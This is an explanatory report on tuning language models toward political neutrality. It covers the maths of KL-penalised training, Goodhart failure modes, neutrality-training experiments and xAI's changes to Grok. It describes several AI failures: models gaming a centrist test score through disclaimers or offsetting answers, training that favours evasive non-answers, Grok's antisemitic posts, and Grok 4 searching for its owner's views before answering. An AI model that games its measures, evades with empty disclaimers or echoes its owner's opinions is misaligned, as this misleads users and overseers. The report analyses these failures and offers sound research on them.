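Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / q(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures how far the model has moved from the reference, and β sets how much this movement costs. To find the best p, define a new set of probabilities:

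p\*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p\* into the expression above turns it into:

β ln Z − β Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / p\*(y)]

The remaining sum is never negative and is zero only when p and p\* are the same, so the best possible result of training is p\*. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) gives the same solution.

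A hypothetical model answers a political question in one of four ways. It usually gives a bare disclaimer, such as a sentence saying it has no political opinions. Less often it takes the left-wing side, and it rarely takes the right-wing side or gives a substantively balanced answer. The developer rewards any response that takes no side with 1 and the others with 0, and sets β to 0.2. The numbers are invented for illustration.

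| Response | Probability before | Reward | q × exp(r/β) | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare disclaimer | 0.60 | 1 | 89.05 | 0.920 |
| Substantive balance | 0.05 | 1 | 7.42 | 0.077 |
| Left-wing side | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| Right-wing side | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Training succeeds by the developer's measure, as the share of responses that take no side rises from 65% to 99.6%. But 92% of all responses are now bare disclaimers. Balanced answers rise only from 5% to about 8%, and disclaimers outnumber them 12 to 1, as they did before training.

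The ratio stays the same because the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same number. Changing β would not help, since it changes that number for both. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, and evidence that fits two hypotheses equally well does not change their relative odds.

Actual training may not reach this solution and could do worse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising reward tends to make a model favour a few of several equally good outcomes, and that the penalty only counteracts this tendency. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace a loss of variety to the penalised objective itself, whatever algorithm the developer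 uses. Neither paper is about politics, but both suggest that a rare balanced answer could become even rarer.

The formula also shows which of the 56 ways to reach zero on the invented test would be most likely. Suppose the reference model gives a left-wing answer 95% of the time on five of the eight left-wing statements, but only 60% of the time on the other three. Assume that its answers are independent and that the reward depends only on the final score. Compare an answer sheet that reverses the three uncertain answers with one that reverses three of the firm ones:

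(0.95/0.05)³ × (0.40/0.60)³ ≈ 2,000

After training, the model is about 2,000 times as likely to produce the first sheet. The model would keep its firmest left-wing answers and offset them with right-wing answers to questions on which it had barely leaned either way. A user who asked about one of the five topics with the firmest answers would notice no difference.

### When the model cannot refuse

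A developer can easily stop rewarding disclaimers, for instance by counting only the four listed answers. But the reward still depends only on how the model answers a fixed set of statements in a particular format. A model might reach the centre because training has changed how it handles politics in general, or because it has learned a suitable answer to each of the 62 statements, or a habit of answering mildly whenever a prompt lists "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

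Both models would get the full reward. The penalty would not reliably distinguish them, because the developer normally calculates it on the training prompts, not on the essays and conversations where the models differ. The outcome depends on how far a change learned on the questionnaire spreads to other tasks, which cannot be predicted from the formula.

Training seems quite likely to change only how a model answers the test, since models already answer differently when the wording or format changes. Debevc and colleagues found that most runs moved slightly closer to the centre when the prompt reminded the model that it was taking a political test. They attribute this to the framing of the task and do not think the models became more neutral. Training could strengthen this shift without affecting the model's answers outside the test.

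A model's position can also move when it reasons in writing before answering. When Debevc and colleagues had the Qwen models do this, the scores moved about 1.9 points to the left and 1.5 points toward the libertarian end, compared with choosing an answer directly. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two procedures, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a developer who trains a model to score at the centre when it answers directly cannot assume that it will stay there when it reasons first.

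Large changes in score can also leave other behaviour mostly intact. Assigning roles to Gemma 3 12B moved its economic score from −2.73 to as high as +6.94 and as low as −7.42. When Debevc and colleagues used the same kinds of roles in a test of hate-speech detection, the roles and their wording accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the probability that a model called a text hateful, on a scale from 0 to 1. This evidence is indirect, because classifying hate speech is very different from writing about politics, and prompting is different from training.

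### The kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a centrist score, and a developer would need different precautions against each.

Regressional failure occurs when a developer selects a model using a noisy measure. Suppose a developer tests many versions of a model whose true economic scores average −4, and half of the variation in the measured scores is noise. If the true scores and the noise are normally distributed, a version that scored 0 has an expected retest score of −2, because part of its apparent neutrality was luck. Retesting would expose this problem but would not detect a model that scores as neutral by guessing.

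Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds over an ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. Among capable chatbots, a score closer to the centre might well go with more balanced writing. But a model that scores almost exactly zero after heavy training may instead resemble Gemma 3 1B and the base models, whose answers barely depend on the questionnaire's statements. A developer who had studied only ordinary chatbots would have no warning of this.

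Causal failure occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what it was supposed to reflect. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters pupils' grades, which doesn't change what the pupils have learned. Training a model on the Political Compass Test's own statements, paired with the desired answers, is fairly similar.

They also describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, which makes results on one test less informative about results on another. A language model could likewise learn to give mild answers to any multiple-choice question about politics. It would then also score closer to the centre on 8 Values and the Nolan Test, and the developer might take this as independent confirmation.

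*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of causal failure from language model training. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long, but rewarding length makes answers longer without making them more informative. Caveats may work the same way. They can be a sign of balance because writers who understand both sides of a dispute often add them, but a model can add caveats without presenting either side well.

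In adversarial failure, someone exploits a measure because their aims differ from those of the person who set it. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward. A government that bought models according to their questionnaire scores would give vendors a similar incentive to find the cheapest way to get a centrist score. This could happen even if the vendor never lied and the model had no aims of its own.

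*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. In the paper's simple model, the measure equals the goal plus an error. The weak form appears when the errors are normally distributed. The strong form appears when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, and the highest-scoring cases then tend to be worse on the goal itself. Training that replaces useful answers with disclaimers would be harmful in this sense, even though the score keeps improving.

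### When the argument fails

Training for neutrality does not have to fail. The argument above depends on three conditions, each of which a developer can change: the reward treats empty and balanced responses alike, the set of prompts is narrow, and the model rarely gives balanced answers to begin with.

Rewarding usefulness has the most direct effect. In the worked example, a reward of 0 for disclaimers would raise the balanced answers from 5% of the probability to about 89%. If disclaimers instead received 0.5 and balanced answers 1, the two would end up almost equally common. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this kind, multiplying a score for balance by one for usefulness so that an unhelpful response receives nothing. The difficulty is then getting the judge model to detect empty answers.

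Varied prompts make it harder for a model to reach a centrist score by learning one format. A developer could reword the statements, reverse their meaning, and add essays and ordinary questions. Changing only the order of the answers is not enough and can be counterproductive. Debevc and colleagues average over four answer orders so that a model that always picks the first answer, for example, scores at the centre. This helps detect a political lean, because a habit of picking the first answer no longer looks like a political view. But training toward this average would reward the model for ignoring the statements.

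To stop a model from earning a centrist score by guessing, the developer could reward it only if its answers also stay consistent when the wording changes. A model with firm left-wing views on half of the topics and firm right-wing views on the rest would still pass, so the developer would also need to check each topic separately.

The starting model matters because the formula preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded responses. If the first two probabilities in the worked example were swapped, 92% of the responses after training would be balanced and 8% would be disclaimers. The result depends on the model's initial probabilities for the prompts used in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually presented both sides in free text but refused to answer most Smartvote questions. The same reward could make it more balanced if the developer trained it on open questions, but more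 evasive if they trained it on the questionnaire.

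## What have experiments in tuning models toward neutrality found?

Experiments have found that training can make a language model treat opposing political sides more evenly without making it refuse more often, at least when the reward also depends on how useful the response is. The best evidence comes from a study published in May 2026 by Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit. They trained on free text rather than questionnaire answers, so their experiment tests a neutrality target designed to prevent empty answers, which is a much easier case than a centrist score.

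### Measuring framing and help separately

Phan and colleagues look for what they call covert political bias, a slant in how a model handles a topic rather than in the opinions it states. In their main example, GPT-5.5 received the same request about Christianity and about Islam. It wrote a long critique of Christianity, with sections on abuse, colonialism and persecution. For Islam, it declined to write "a blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead, though either response might seem reasonable on its own.

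To test for this systematically, they paired 50 left-coded topics with right-coded counterparts, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to describe every topic as good, bad, right and wrong, using five wordings, which gives 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 pairs of responses. GPT-5.5 then acted as the judge model and graded two things:

- Symmetry of framing, which the paper calls Sentiment Consistency. The judge reads both responses in a pair and grades the difference in treatment from 0 (none) to 2 (frequent). It has a list of 38 techniques to look for, such as scare quotes, or writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it.
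- Help, which the paper calls Helpfulness Consistency. The judge reads each response separately and grades from 0 to 2 how well it does what the user asked. A response loses marks for refusing, for heavy caveats, and for listing pros and cons when the user wanted one side.

The averages become percentages, with higher scores better on both measures.

Despite its name, Helpfulness Consistency averages a model's helpfulness across the two sides instead of comparing them. A model that always helped the left and never helped the right would score 50%, the same as a model that half-helped everyone. Very high scores limit the possible gap between the sides. If a model scores 95%, its help for one side can be at most 10 points better than its help for the other.

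A developer needs both measures because existing models with similar symmetry scores can differ greatly in how helpful they are. Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, scored 48.6% for symmetry, the highest of any model that Phan and colleagues had not trained themselves. It also had the lowest help score, 24.4%. Grok 4.1 Fast was nearly as symmetric, at 47.4%, but scored 87.6% for help.

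### Does rewarding symmetry alone make a model evasive?

Phan and colleagues say that a model trained only for symmetry learns to hedge, refuse and present both sides, whatever the user asked for. This is plausible, because a response with little content contains little slant for a judge to find.

But they assert this without demonstrating it. They cite a plot of the two measures as motivation for their design, but neither the text nor the tables give results for a model trained on symmetry alone. It is also unclear which reward they mean, since their own symmetry reward already includes a grade for usefulness. Claude 3 Opus shows that a model can be symmetric and unhelpful, but Anthropic trained it for many purposes, so its scores do not show that a symmetry reward was the cause.

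They also claim that training only for helpfulness would make a model adopt whatever position the user requested and leave its slant in place. This seems less convincing, because a model that argued equally hard for whichever side the user named would be treating the sides alike, and the judge is instructed to grade differences in treatment. Some helpful models do have low symmetry scores, such as Mistral Medium 3.5, which scored 82.9% for helpfulness and 31.1% for symmetry, but it may have argued better for some topics than for their counterparts.

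### A reward that multiplies framing by usefulness

Phan and colleagues' method, Political Consistency Training, uses about 1,000 prompts on topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. A language model first removed topics without a clear left–right divide in American or Western politics.

Half of the prompts are one-sided requests, such as "Tell me how good stricter gun control laws are for public safety". A judge model grades responses to these only on helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 5. A refusal gets −2 points. A response with specific evidence gets 1 point, or 2 if it also addresses strong counterarguments in a measured tone while still taking a position.

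The other half are open requests, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two anchor responses to each request. Its instructions were to pose as a neutral assistant while secretly giving the topic a left-wing spin in one response and a right-wing spin in the other. During training, the same model acts as the judge and places each new response on a five-point scale between the anchors. It also grades the substance of the response. The two grades become points, which the training procedure multiplies:

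reward = framing points × substance points

A balanced response gets 4 framing points, a somewhat slanted one 2 and a strongly slanted one 1. Substance earns 0, 1 or 3 points. The possible rewards are:

| Substance of the response | Strongly slanted | Somewhat slanted | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken, generic or only a list of facts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some substance, but an empty conclusion | 1 | 2 | 4 |
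| Specific evidence and a real conclusion | 3 | 6 | 12 |

Multiplying the points stops a model from making up for an empty response by being neutral, because a response with no points for substance earns nothing overall. If the points were added, a balanced but empty response would earn 4 + 0 = 4, the same as a substantive response with a strong slant, which would earn 1 + 3 = 4.

The reward can still favor fence-sitting. A balanced response with an empty conclusion earns 4 points, while a substantive but strongly slanted one earns 3, so a model that could produce only those two kinds of response would earn more by fence-sitting. The one-sided requests probably counteract this, since fence-sitting on them earns a negative reward.

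To get the top grade for substance, a response must reach "a genuine evaluative conclusion". The conclusion may be qualified or favour neither side overall, but it has to commit to a judgment. A developer who thinks a chatbot should leave political judgments to the user would therefore need to change this reward before using it.

### Results for Qwen3-14B

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge during training and GPT-5.5 for the main evaluation, so that the model could not score well merely by fitting the judge used in training. They also used a set of paired prompts published by Anthropic, with Anthropic's grading instructions.

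| Qwen3-14B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry of framing | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Help | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even treatment on Anthropic's prompts | 82% | 98% |
| Refusals on Anthropic's prompts | 4% | 0% |
| Responses to Anthropic's prompts that add opposing views | 39% | 43% |

Refusals had little room to fall because the model rarely refused before training. The rise in helpfulness is more informative, because the untrained model often responded but hedged, moralised or gave no evidence, and a count of refusals would have missed most of this. Encouragingly, the last row suggests that the model did not become more helpful by ceasing to mention the other side.

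The model became much more symmetric but is still far from fully symmetric. If the percentage is a simple rescaling of the judge's grades, the average difference in treatment fell from about 1.58 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2. The trained model still scored higher on both measures than every commercial model in the main comparison, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

This comparison somewhat favors the trained model, because "Tell me how good X is" appears both in its training and among the five evaluation wordings. But the model's symmetry score rose with all five, by 40 points with that wording and by between 33 and 55 points with the other four. Its help scores also varied much less with the wording after training. They ranged from 33.4% to 69.1% before training and from 92.0% to 96.5% afterwards.

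Commercial models' scores depended much more on prompt format. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 18.0% for symmetry when the prompt began "Tell me how" and 71.0% when it began "Argue that". Evaluations that replace a questionnaire with paired prompts therefore still need to test several wordings.

### Did the model move to the political centre?

Phan and colleagues also gave the model a forced-choice test other than the Political Compass Test. They showed it two American policy proposals at a time, from a list of 136, and it had to answer A or B. They used its choices to estimate how much it valued each policy, then placed the model on an axis with politicians and party platforms, where Democrats have negative scores and Republicans positive ones.

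| | Position on the main axis |
|---|---|
| Joe Biden | −9.4 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −5.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | +3.0 |
| Mitt Romney | +9.5 |

The midpoint between Biden and Romney is about zero. Training moved the model a little over a third of the way to that point, so it became less left-wing but not centrist. The politicians' positions are estimates, because another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated their choices.

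Refusals complicate the comparison with other models. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes declined to choose, and the researchers counted each refusal as an even split between the two policies, which may have moved its results toward the middle. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused so many of the close choices that the researchers left it out.

The training also affected the model's results on a test that had little to do with policy, even though the training included no questions of that kind. The test used forced choices about outcomes for different groups to estimate how highly the model valued people's lives. Across 13 political orientations, the model's valuations differed from its valuation of moderates by an average factor of about 28 before training and about 5 afterwards, which is still a large inequality.

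These results suggest that training on open requests can partly carry over to forced choices. The experiment does not test whether training on forced choices carries over to essays and conversations.

It is also uncertain how much of the policy shift came from the political content of the training. Phan and colleagues compare the trained model only with the untrained one, and fine-tuning on non-political data can also change a questionnaire score. Kamal and colleagues found that non-political data significantly changed the Political Compass Test score in 26 of 32 comparisons across models, tasks and axes, while political data did so in 24.

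Chance variation in training is unlikely to explain these changes. When Kamal and colleagues repeated the training on one dataset with three random starting points, the results did not differ significantly. They also found the same general pattern on 8 Values. The effect of fine-tuning also depended on the wording of the prompt for Mistral on both axes and for Gemma on the economic axis. A model tuned to the centre under one wording could therefore move differently under another.

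Neutrality training may have caused the shift from −8.1 to −5.0, but without a comparison model given the same amount of training on unrelated material, fine-tuning in general could also explain it. That explanation is less likely for the improvement in symmetry and help, which was large and closely matched what the reward encouraged.

Phan and colleagues point out that the middle position on an issue is not necessarily the one most people could agree on, and they do not treat the midpoint as the ideal. They suggest that developers might instead aim for the preferences of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly selected people who deliberate and recommend policy.

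### How far to trust the grades

All of the grades come from language models. Phan and colleagues repeated the evaluation with three other judges, and the trained model had the highest average under each of them. Its symmetry score varied by judge, from 61.5% with GPT-5.5 to 45.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the untrained model scored only 20.6% with DeepSeek. The direction of the result therefore seems reliable. The judges' agreement is weaker evidence that they recognise balance as people would, because language models may make the same mistakes.

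A more basic problem lies in the anchors, the pairs of left-wing and right-wing responses that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. The training treats a response as balanced if it falls midway between the two. If Gemini spins right-wing topics more gently than left-wing ones, or the reverse, the midpoint will be off-centre and the trained model will inherit the error. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and audited the anchors. A judge found that 97.6% of Gemini's pairs differed enough to be usable, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's.

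The audit checked whether the two anchors in each pair leaned in the intended directions and how easy it was to tell them apart. It did not check whether they leaned equally far, so a pair could pass even if one anchor was mildly conservative and the other strongly progressive.

The choice of topics also affects what counts as equal treatment. One pair in the evaluation matches systemic racism with rugged individualism. Most people who use the term "systemic racism" mean an injustice, so a request to explain how good it is makes little sense, whereas many people would happily praise rugged individualism. A sensible model would treat these requests differently, and the judge could easily mark it down for that. Most pairs are better matched, but a perfect symmetry score would not always be desirable.

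The topics come from American and Western politics, and each test consists of a single request and response. The model might respond differently to a user who reveals their politics gradually over a long conversation. Phan and colleagues trained only one model, so the method may work better or worse on the much larger models that most people use.

### Prompting instead of training

A system prompt would take far fewer resources than tuning if it worked as well. Anthropic adds instructions on political even-handedness to conversations on its Claude website, but not to requests that developers send directly. Phan and colleagues imitated the website by placing these instructions, slightly reworded, before each test prompt.

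| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without the instructions | With the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry of framing | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| Help | 64.3% | 52.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 51.6% |

Symmetry rose by 11.5 points and helpfulness fell by 11.9, so their average hardly changed. Phan and colleagues conclude that prompting alone does not remove covert bias. The results fit the worry that a model becomes more symmetric by becoming less helpful, but the drop in helpfulness may be partly an artefact of the grading.

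Anthropic instructs the model to make the best case for a position when a user requests it, to refuse only in very extreme cases, and to end the response with opposing perspectives or factual disputes. The judge allows a brief caveat but lowers the grade when a response discusses opposing views at length. A model that followed the instructions by adding two paragraphs on the other side to a strong essay could therefore get a lower grade.

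The grades are consistent with this. According to Phan and colleagues, the instructions mainly turned fully helpful responses into partially helpful ones. Users would disagree about whether a closing section of counterarguments makes an essay better or worse. The average also reflects a choice to weight symmetry and help equally. A developer who cared more about symmetry would consider the instructions an improvement.

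This experiment tested one system prompt on one model. Anthropic's instructions did not match the results of training on these measures, but a prompt that required specific evidence and short counterarguments might do better.

### Can a model learn balance from slanted examples?

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model even-handed even though all its training examples were politically slanted. Developers might face a milder version of this problem if the people or models that supply their feedback lean one way.

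They first generated 3,240 pairs of political prompts. For each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a response in one of four editorial styles: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative or strongly conservative. They then fine-tuned three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on these responses. The training data for the first version contained only the prompts and responses. The data for the second also included a label that correctly described the style of each response. The third version, a control, was trained with the same labels in random order.

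After training, they gave the labelled model "UNBIASED", a label it had not been trained on. The idea is that a model trained with correct labels can associate the slant with the label instead of learning it as the normal way to write. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the responses to 1,350 new pairs of prompts from Anthropic's evaluation.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.8% | 3.8% |
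| Fine-tuning with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Fine-tuning with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| No fine-tuning | 82.0% | 8.7% |

Correct labels improved even-handedness by 15 points and reduced refusals. Shuffled labels had no such effect, so the extra text in the prompt cannot explain the gain. Harris and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds but still describe the results as directional, because the judge belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the training examples and may favour that model's style.

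The original model was far more even-handed than any of the fine-tuned ones, so labels limited the damage from slanted data but did not make the model more balanced than it was at the start. The original model also refused most often, which may have inflated its score. However, refusals can explain only part of its 17.2-point lead over the labelled model. Even if every refusal came in a matched pair and the judge counted all of those pairs as even-handed, they would contribute at most 8.7 points.

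### Tuning on political writing

Rozado gave political tests to 24 conversational models and, in the same study, fine-tuned models toward chosen political positions. One of these, DepolarizingGPT, was meant to be moderate. According to an op-ed in The Fulcrum, an American news site, work on DepolarizingGPT began when Steve McIntosh read about Rozado's work and proposed that they build a model to reduce political polarisation.

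DepolarizingGPT gives a left-wing, a right-wing and a "depolarizing" answer to each question. Its creators tuned the left-wing answers on magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* and on writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and the right-wing answers on *National Review*, *City Journal* and writers such as Thomas Sowell. They tuned the depolarizing answers on material from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank that McIntosh co-founded.

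Phan and colleagues summarise Rozado's study as showing that light fine-tuning can shift a model to an arbitrary position on the political spectrum. A centrist score therefore looks technically easy to reach, but reaching it is little evidence that the model is neutral. The institute has its own policy platform, which tries to combine progressive, modernist and traditional values, and The Fulcrum describes the depolarizing answers as an attempt to "transcend centrism". A model that argued for this platform might score near the centre of a questionnaire while promoting one organisation's programme. However, the three-answer design also gives users both partisan cases, which a single centrist answer would not.

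Tuning on political writing can change free text as well as questionnaire answers. In a later analysis, Rozado found that his left-wing and right-wing models wrote about public figures with the sentiment expected from their training. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda reached a similar result in *PoliTune* with Llama 3 8B and an early Mistral model. They used posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from left-leaning parts of Reddit. A larger model filtered the posts, turned them into instructions, and wrote one response that fitted the intended ideology and one that opposed it.

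Agiza and colleagues tested the models repeatedly during training, using the Political Compass Test and open questions about subjects such as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. GPT-4 scored the answers to the open questions from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The right-wing versions moved right on both tests, with open answers scoring close to 20, and the left-wing versions moved left. The open test was small, with only five questions listed in the paper, two of them identical.

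A scored answer can also conflict with the reason given for it. Asked whether controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment, a tuned Llama model strongly agreed, but its reason was that unemployment is "a sign of a bad economy", which favors disagreeing. The questionnaire would still record strong agreement.

The results from these partisan models don't show that a model tuned to a centrist score will also write in a balanced way. A model can reach the far right of the map only by giving mostly right-wing answers, but it can reach the middle with very different sets of answers. The same training method could therefore produce consistent behaviour when the target is partisan but inconsistent behaviour when the target is the centre.

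### Training on the questionnaire itself

None of these researchers trained a model on questionnaire answers and then examined its free writing. Phan and colleagues rewarded responses to open requests, and Harris and colleagues used slanted writing. Rozado used political text, as did Agiza and colleagues. Kamal and colleagues measured questionnaire scores after training on ordinary tasks. These results are relevant to what might happen if a developer trained directly for a centrist score, but they do not settle the question.

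In a fairly simple direct test, a researcher could reward one copy of a model for scoring near the centre of the Political Compass Test, and give a second copy the same amount of training on multiple-choice questions about something else. Both copies would then write essays for opposing sides and answer open political questions in several wordings. If the first copy scored near the centre but wrote no more evenly than the second, the training would have changed the score without improving balance. The researcher would also need to grade helpfulness and count refusals separately, in case the essays for opposing sides became more alike because both had become worse.

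## What happened when xAI set out to make Grok more neutral?

A questionnaire result prompted Elon Musk to promise to make xAI's chatbot Grok more neutral, and a later version scored closer to the centre on some questionnaires. When xAI rewrote the system prompt in 2025, Grok's answers moved right on many questions and left on others. There is no public evidence that xAI ever trained Grok on a questionnaire score.

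### The test of December 2023

xAI opened Grok to paying subscribers of X, Musk's social network, on 8 December 2023. The same day, David Rozado posted its Political Compass Test result. Grok landed in the left-libertarian quarter, near ChatGPT and apparently a little further left, according to Business Insider India's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023). It had strongly disagreed, for example, that "the freer the market, the freer the people".

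Musk replied that the chart exaggerated the situation, but said "we are taking immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral". He also called some of the test's questions "outright ridiculous". His examples included the statements that first-generation immigrants can never fully integrate and that whatever is good for the most successful corporations is always good for everyone.

His criticism has some merit. A moderate conservative could easily disagree with both statements because of the words "never" and "always", and the test presumably counts that disagreement as left-wing or libertarian. Rozado agreed that the chart put Grok further left than some of his other tests did, as Oremus reported in *Elon Musk promised an anti-‘woke’ chatbot. It’s not going as planned*. He still thought the direction was clear. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?*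 (2023) quotes his conclusion that Grok's answers on political questions "tend to often be left of center".

### A new score without retraining

Within minutes of Rozado's post, Igor Babuschkin of xAI contacted him with questions about his method. Babuschkin suggested that Rozado give Grok the test again and ask it to explain its answers. When Rozado did this, the result moved toward the centre.

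The account of this second test comes from *Musk's AI as 'far left' as ChatGPT* (2023), an article by the Russian state outlet RT. The article gives the direction of the change but not its size. RT is a weak source, but the reported direction is fairly credible because it weakens the headline's claim.

RT published the article on 9 December, about a day after the first result, so xAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in between. It could have edited the system prompt, since Musk said Grok was "improving by the hour", but the change in format is the simpler explanation.

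Asking for explanations could plausibly have this effect because a language model writes a response piece by piece, and each piece depends on what it has already written. If Grok gave reasons before it chose, making a point for each side could have made "agree" a more natural conclusion than "strongly agree", moving the score closer to the centre. If it chose first, the request for reasons could still have made the exchange look less like a quiz and more like a discussion.

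The second test matters because the effect of a change in format can be mistaken for progress by the developer. The wordings that Röttger and colleagues compared could have led to the same mistake. To measure the effect of any retraining, Rozado would have needed to test the old and new versions of Grok in both formats.

Babuschkin's suggestion was reasonable, since people who ask a chatbot about politics usually get reasons along with an answer. But a developer who can choose the format can choose whichever gives the better score. Asking for reasons also doesn't always bring scores closer to neutral. The Qwen models that Debevc and colleagues tested moved further left when they reasoned before answering.

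The promised action had little visible effect at first. Two weeks after the launch, Washington Post journalists confirmed that Grok still answered "yes" when asked whether trans women are real women, and still said that vaccines do not cause autism. Some users on the right had complained about both answers. The answer about vaccines is correct, so changing it to satisfy those users would have made Grok less accurate without making it more neutral.

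Musk blamed the internet text Grok was trained on, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense". Rozado also thought Grok and ChatGPT probably gave similar answers because they were trained on similar text. Oremus reports that Musk and X did not respond when asked what they were doing to change Grok's politics.

### Closer to the centre on average

Grok also scored left of centre in Rozado's 2024 study of 24 conversational models, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left*. Rozado later gave newer models four popular political tests. *New results of state of the art LLMs* reports that these models still leaned left, but that Grok 3 appeared closer to the centre on average. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Musk has shared research that makes the same comparison.

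This is the closest thing to evidence that Musk kept his promise. It is limited because Grok 3 was a new model and may have differed from the first Grok in many ways unrelated to politics. Averaging the four tests can also hide disagreement between them, just as averaging answers can. A commenter who runs a competing set of tests asked whether the result would hold if Rozado scored refusals and hedging separately. Rozado describes these questionnaires as only one way to study a model's politics.

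### The New York Times analysis

xAI also changed Grok's answers by editing its system prompt. In September 2025 the New York Times published an analysis of what these edits had done. The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC at the University of Chicago, a survey research organisation, and sent them to Grok through its API, the interface that software developers use. To recreate earlier versions, they added the system prompts that xAI had used at different times, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* explains.

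They asked the questions repeatedly, and WUSF (2025), a public radio station, reports that the study covered thousands of answers. If that means at least 2,000 answers to the 41 questions, that is about 49 per question across all the versions. Random variation in Grok's wording is therefore unlikely to explain a shift on half of the questions.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes how the July instructions differed from those of two months earlier. Together with accounts of the Times analysis, this gives the following sequence:

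| Date in 2025 | System prompt | Grok's answers |
|---|---|---|
| May | Do not automatically defer to mainstream authority or media | It would not say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 |
| About 6 July | Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased; do not avoid "politically incorrect" claims that have support | It linked the left with more violent incidents |
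| After antisemitic posts in early July | xAI temporarily removed the "politically incorrect" instruction | They moved sharply left |
| 11 July | Do not "blindly trust" secondary sources such as mainstream media | More than half were further right than in May, and about a third were further left |

In the antisemitic posts, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It then moved to the left, but only for days, according to heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. On 15 July xAI restored the "politically incorrect" instruction.

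Some of the most striking examples probably overstate the longer trend. On 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, and on 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. Grok gave the first answer around the time of its brief move to the left, so part of the change may have been a return to its earlier position.

By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved right mainly on government and the economy, and left mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder writes that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, but the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) says these answers "had moved to the left".

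The difference matters for anyone who relies on an overall score. Suppose that 21 of the 41 answers moved one step to the right, 14 moved one step to the left and 6 stayed the same. The average would move right by only:

(21 − 14) / 41 ≈ 0.17 steps

Yet 35 of the answers would have changed. If Grok had started somewhat left of centre on every subject, this shift would also have brought its average closer to the centre while widening the gap between its economic and social answers. The step sizes are invented, but heise reports that the gap between subject areas did grow.

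The Times took the social answers as a sign that Musk's control over Grok has limits. It is unclear why those answers moved left. An instruction to be blunt might strengthen whatever lean a model already has on a subject, but that would not easily explain why the economic answers moved right.

The reporters also tested a version of Grok for businesses that runs without these instructions. It gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini, so xAI's instructions moved Grok away from neutrality on these questions. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT and Gemini have leaned left in many studies, so "neutral" here may partly mean typical of other chatbots.

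### Prompts, training and other aims

xAI changed Grok's underlying model that summer as well as its system prompt, replacing Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, according to PolitiFact. If the Times reporters used the same underlying model for every date, their results isolate the effect of the prompts. But people who used Grok on X in May and again in mid-July got both a different model and different instructions.

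When a user asked "What do you think?", Grok 4 also searched for what xAI or Musk had said. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI attributed this partly to the model itself, which reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and then ran the search to align itself with the company. Disclaiming an opinion would look neutral on its own, but here it led the model toward repeating its owner's views.

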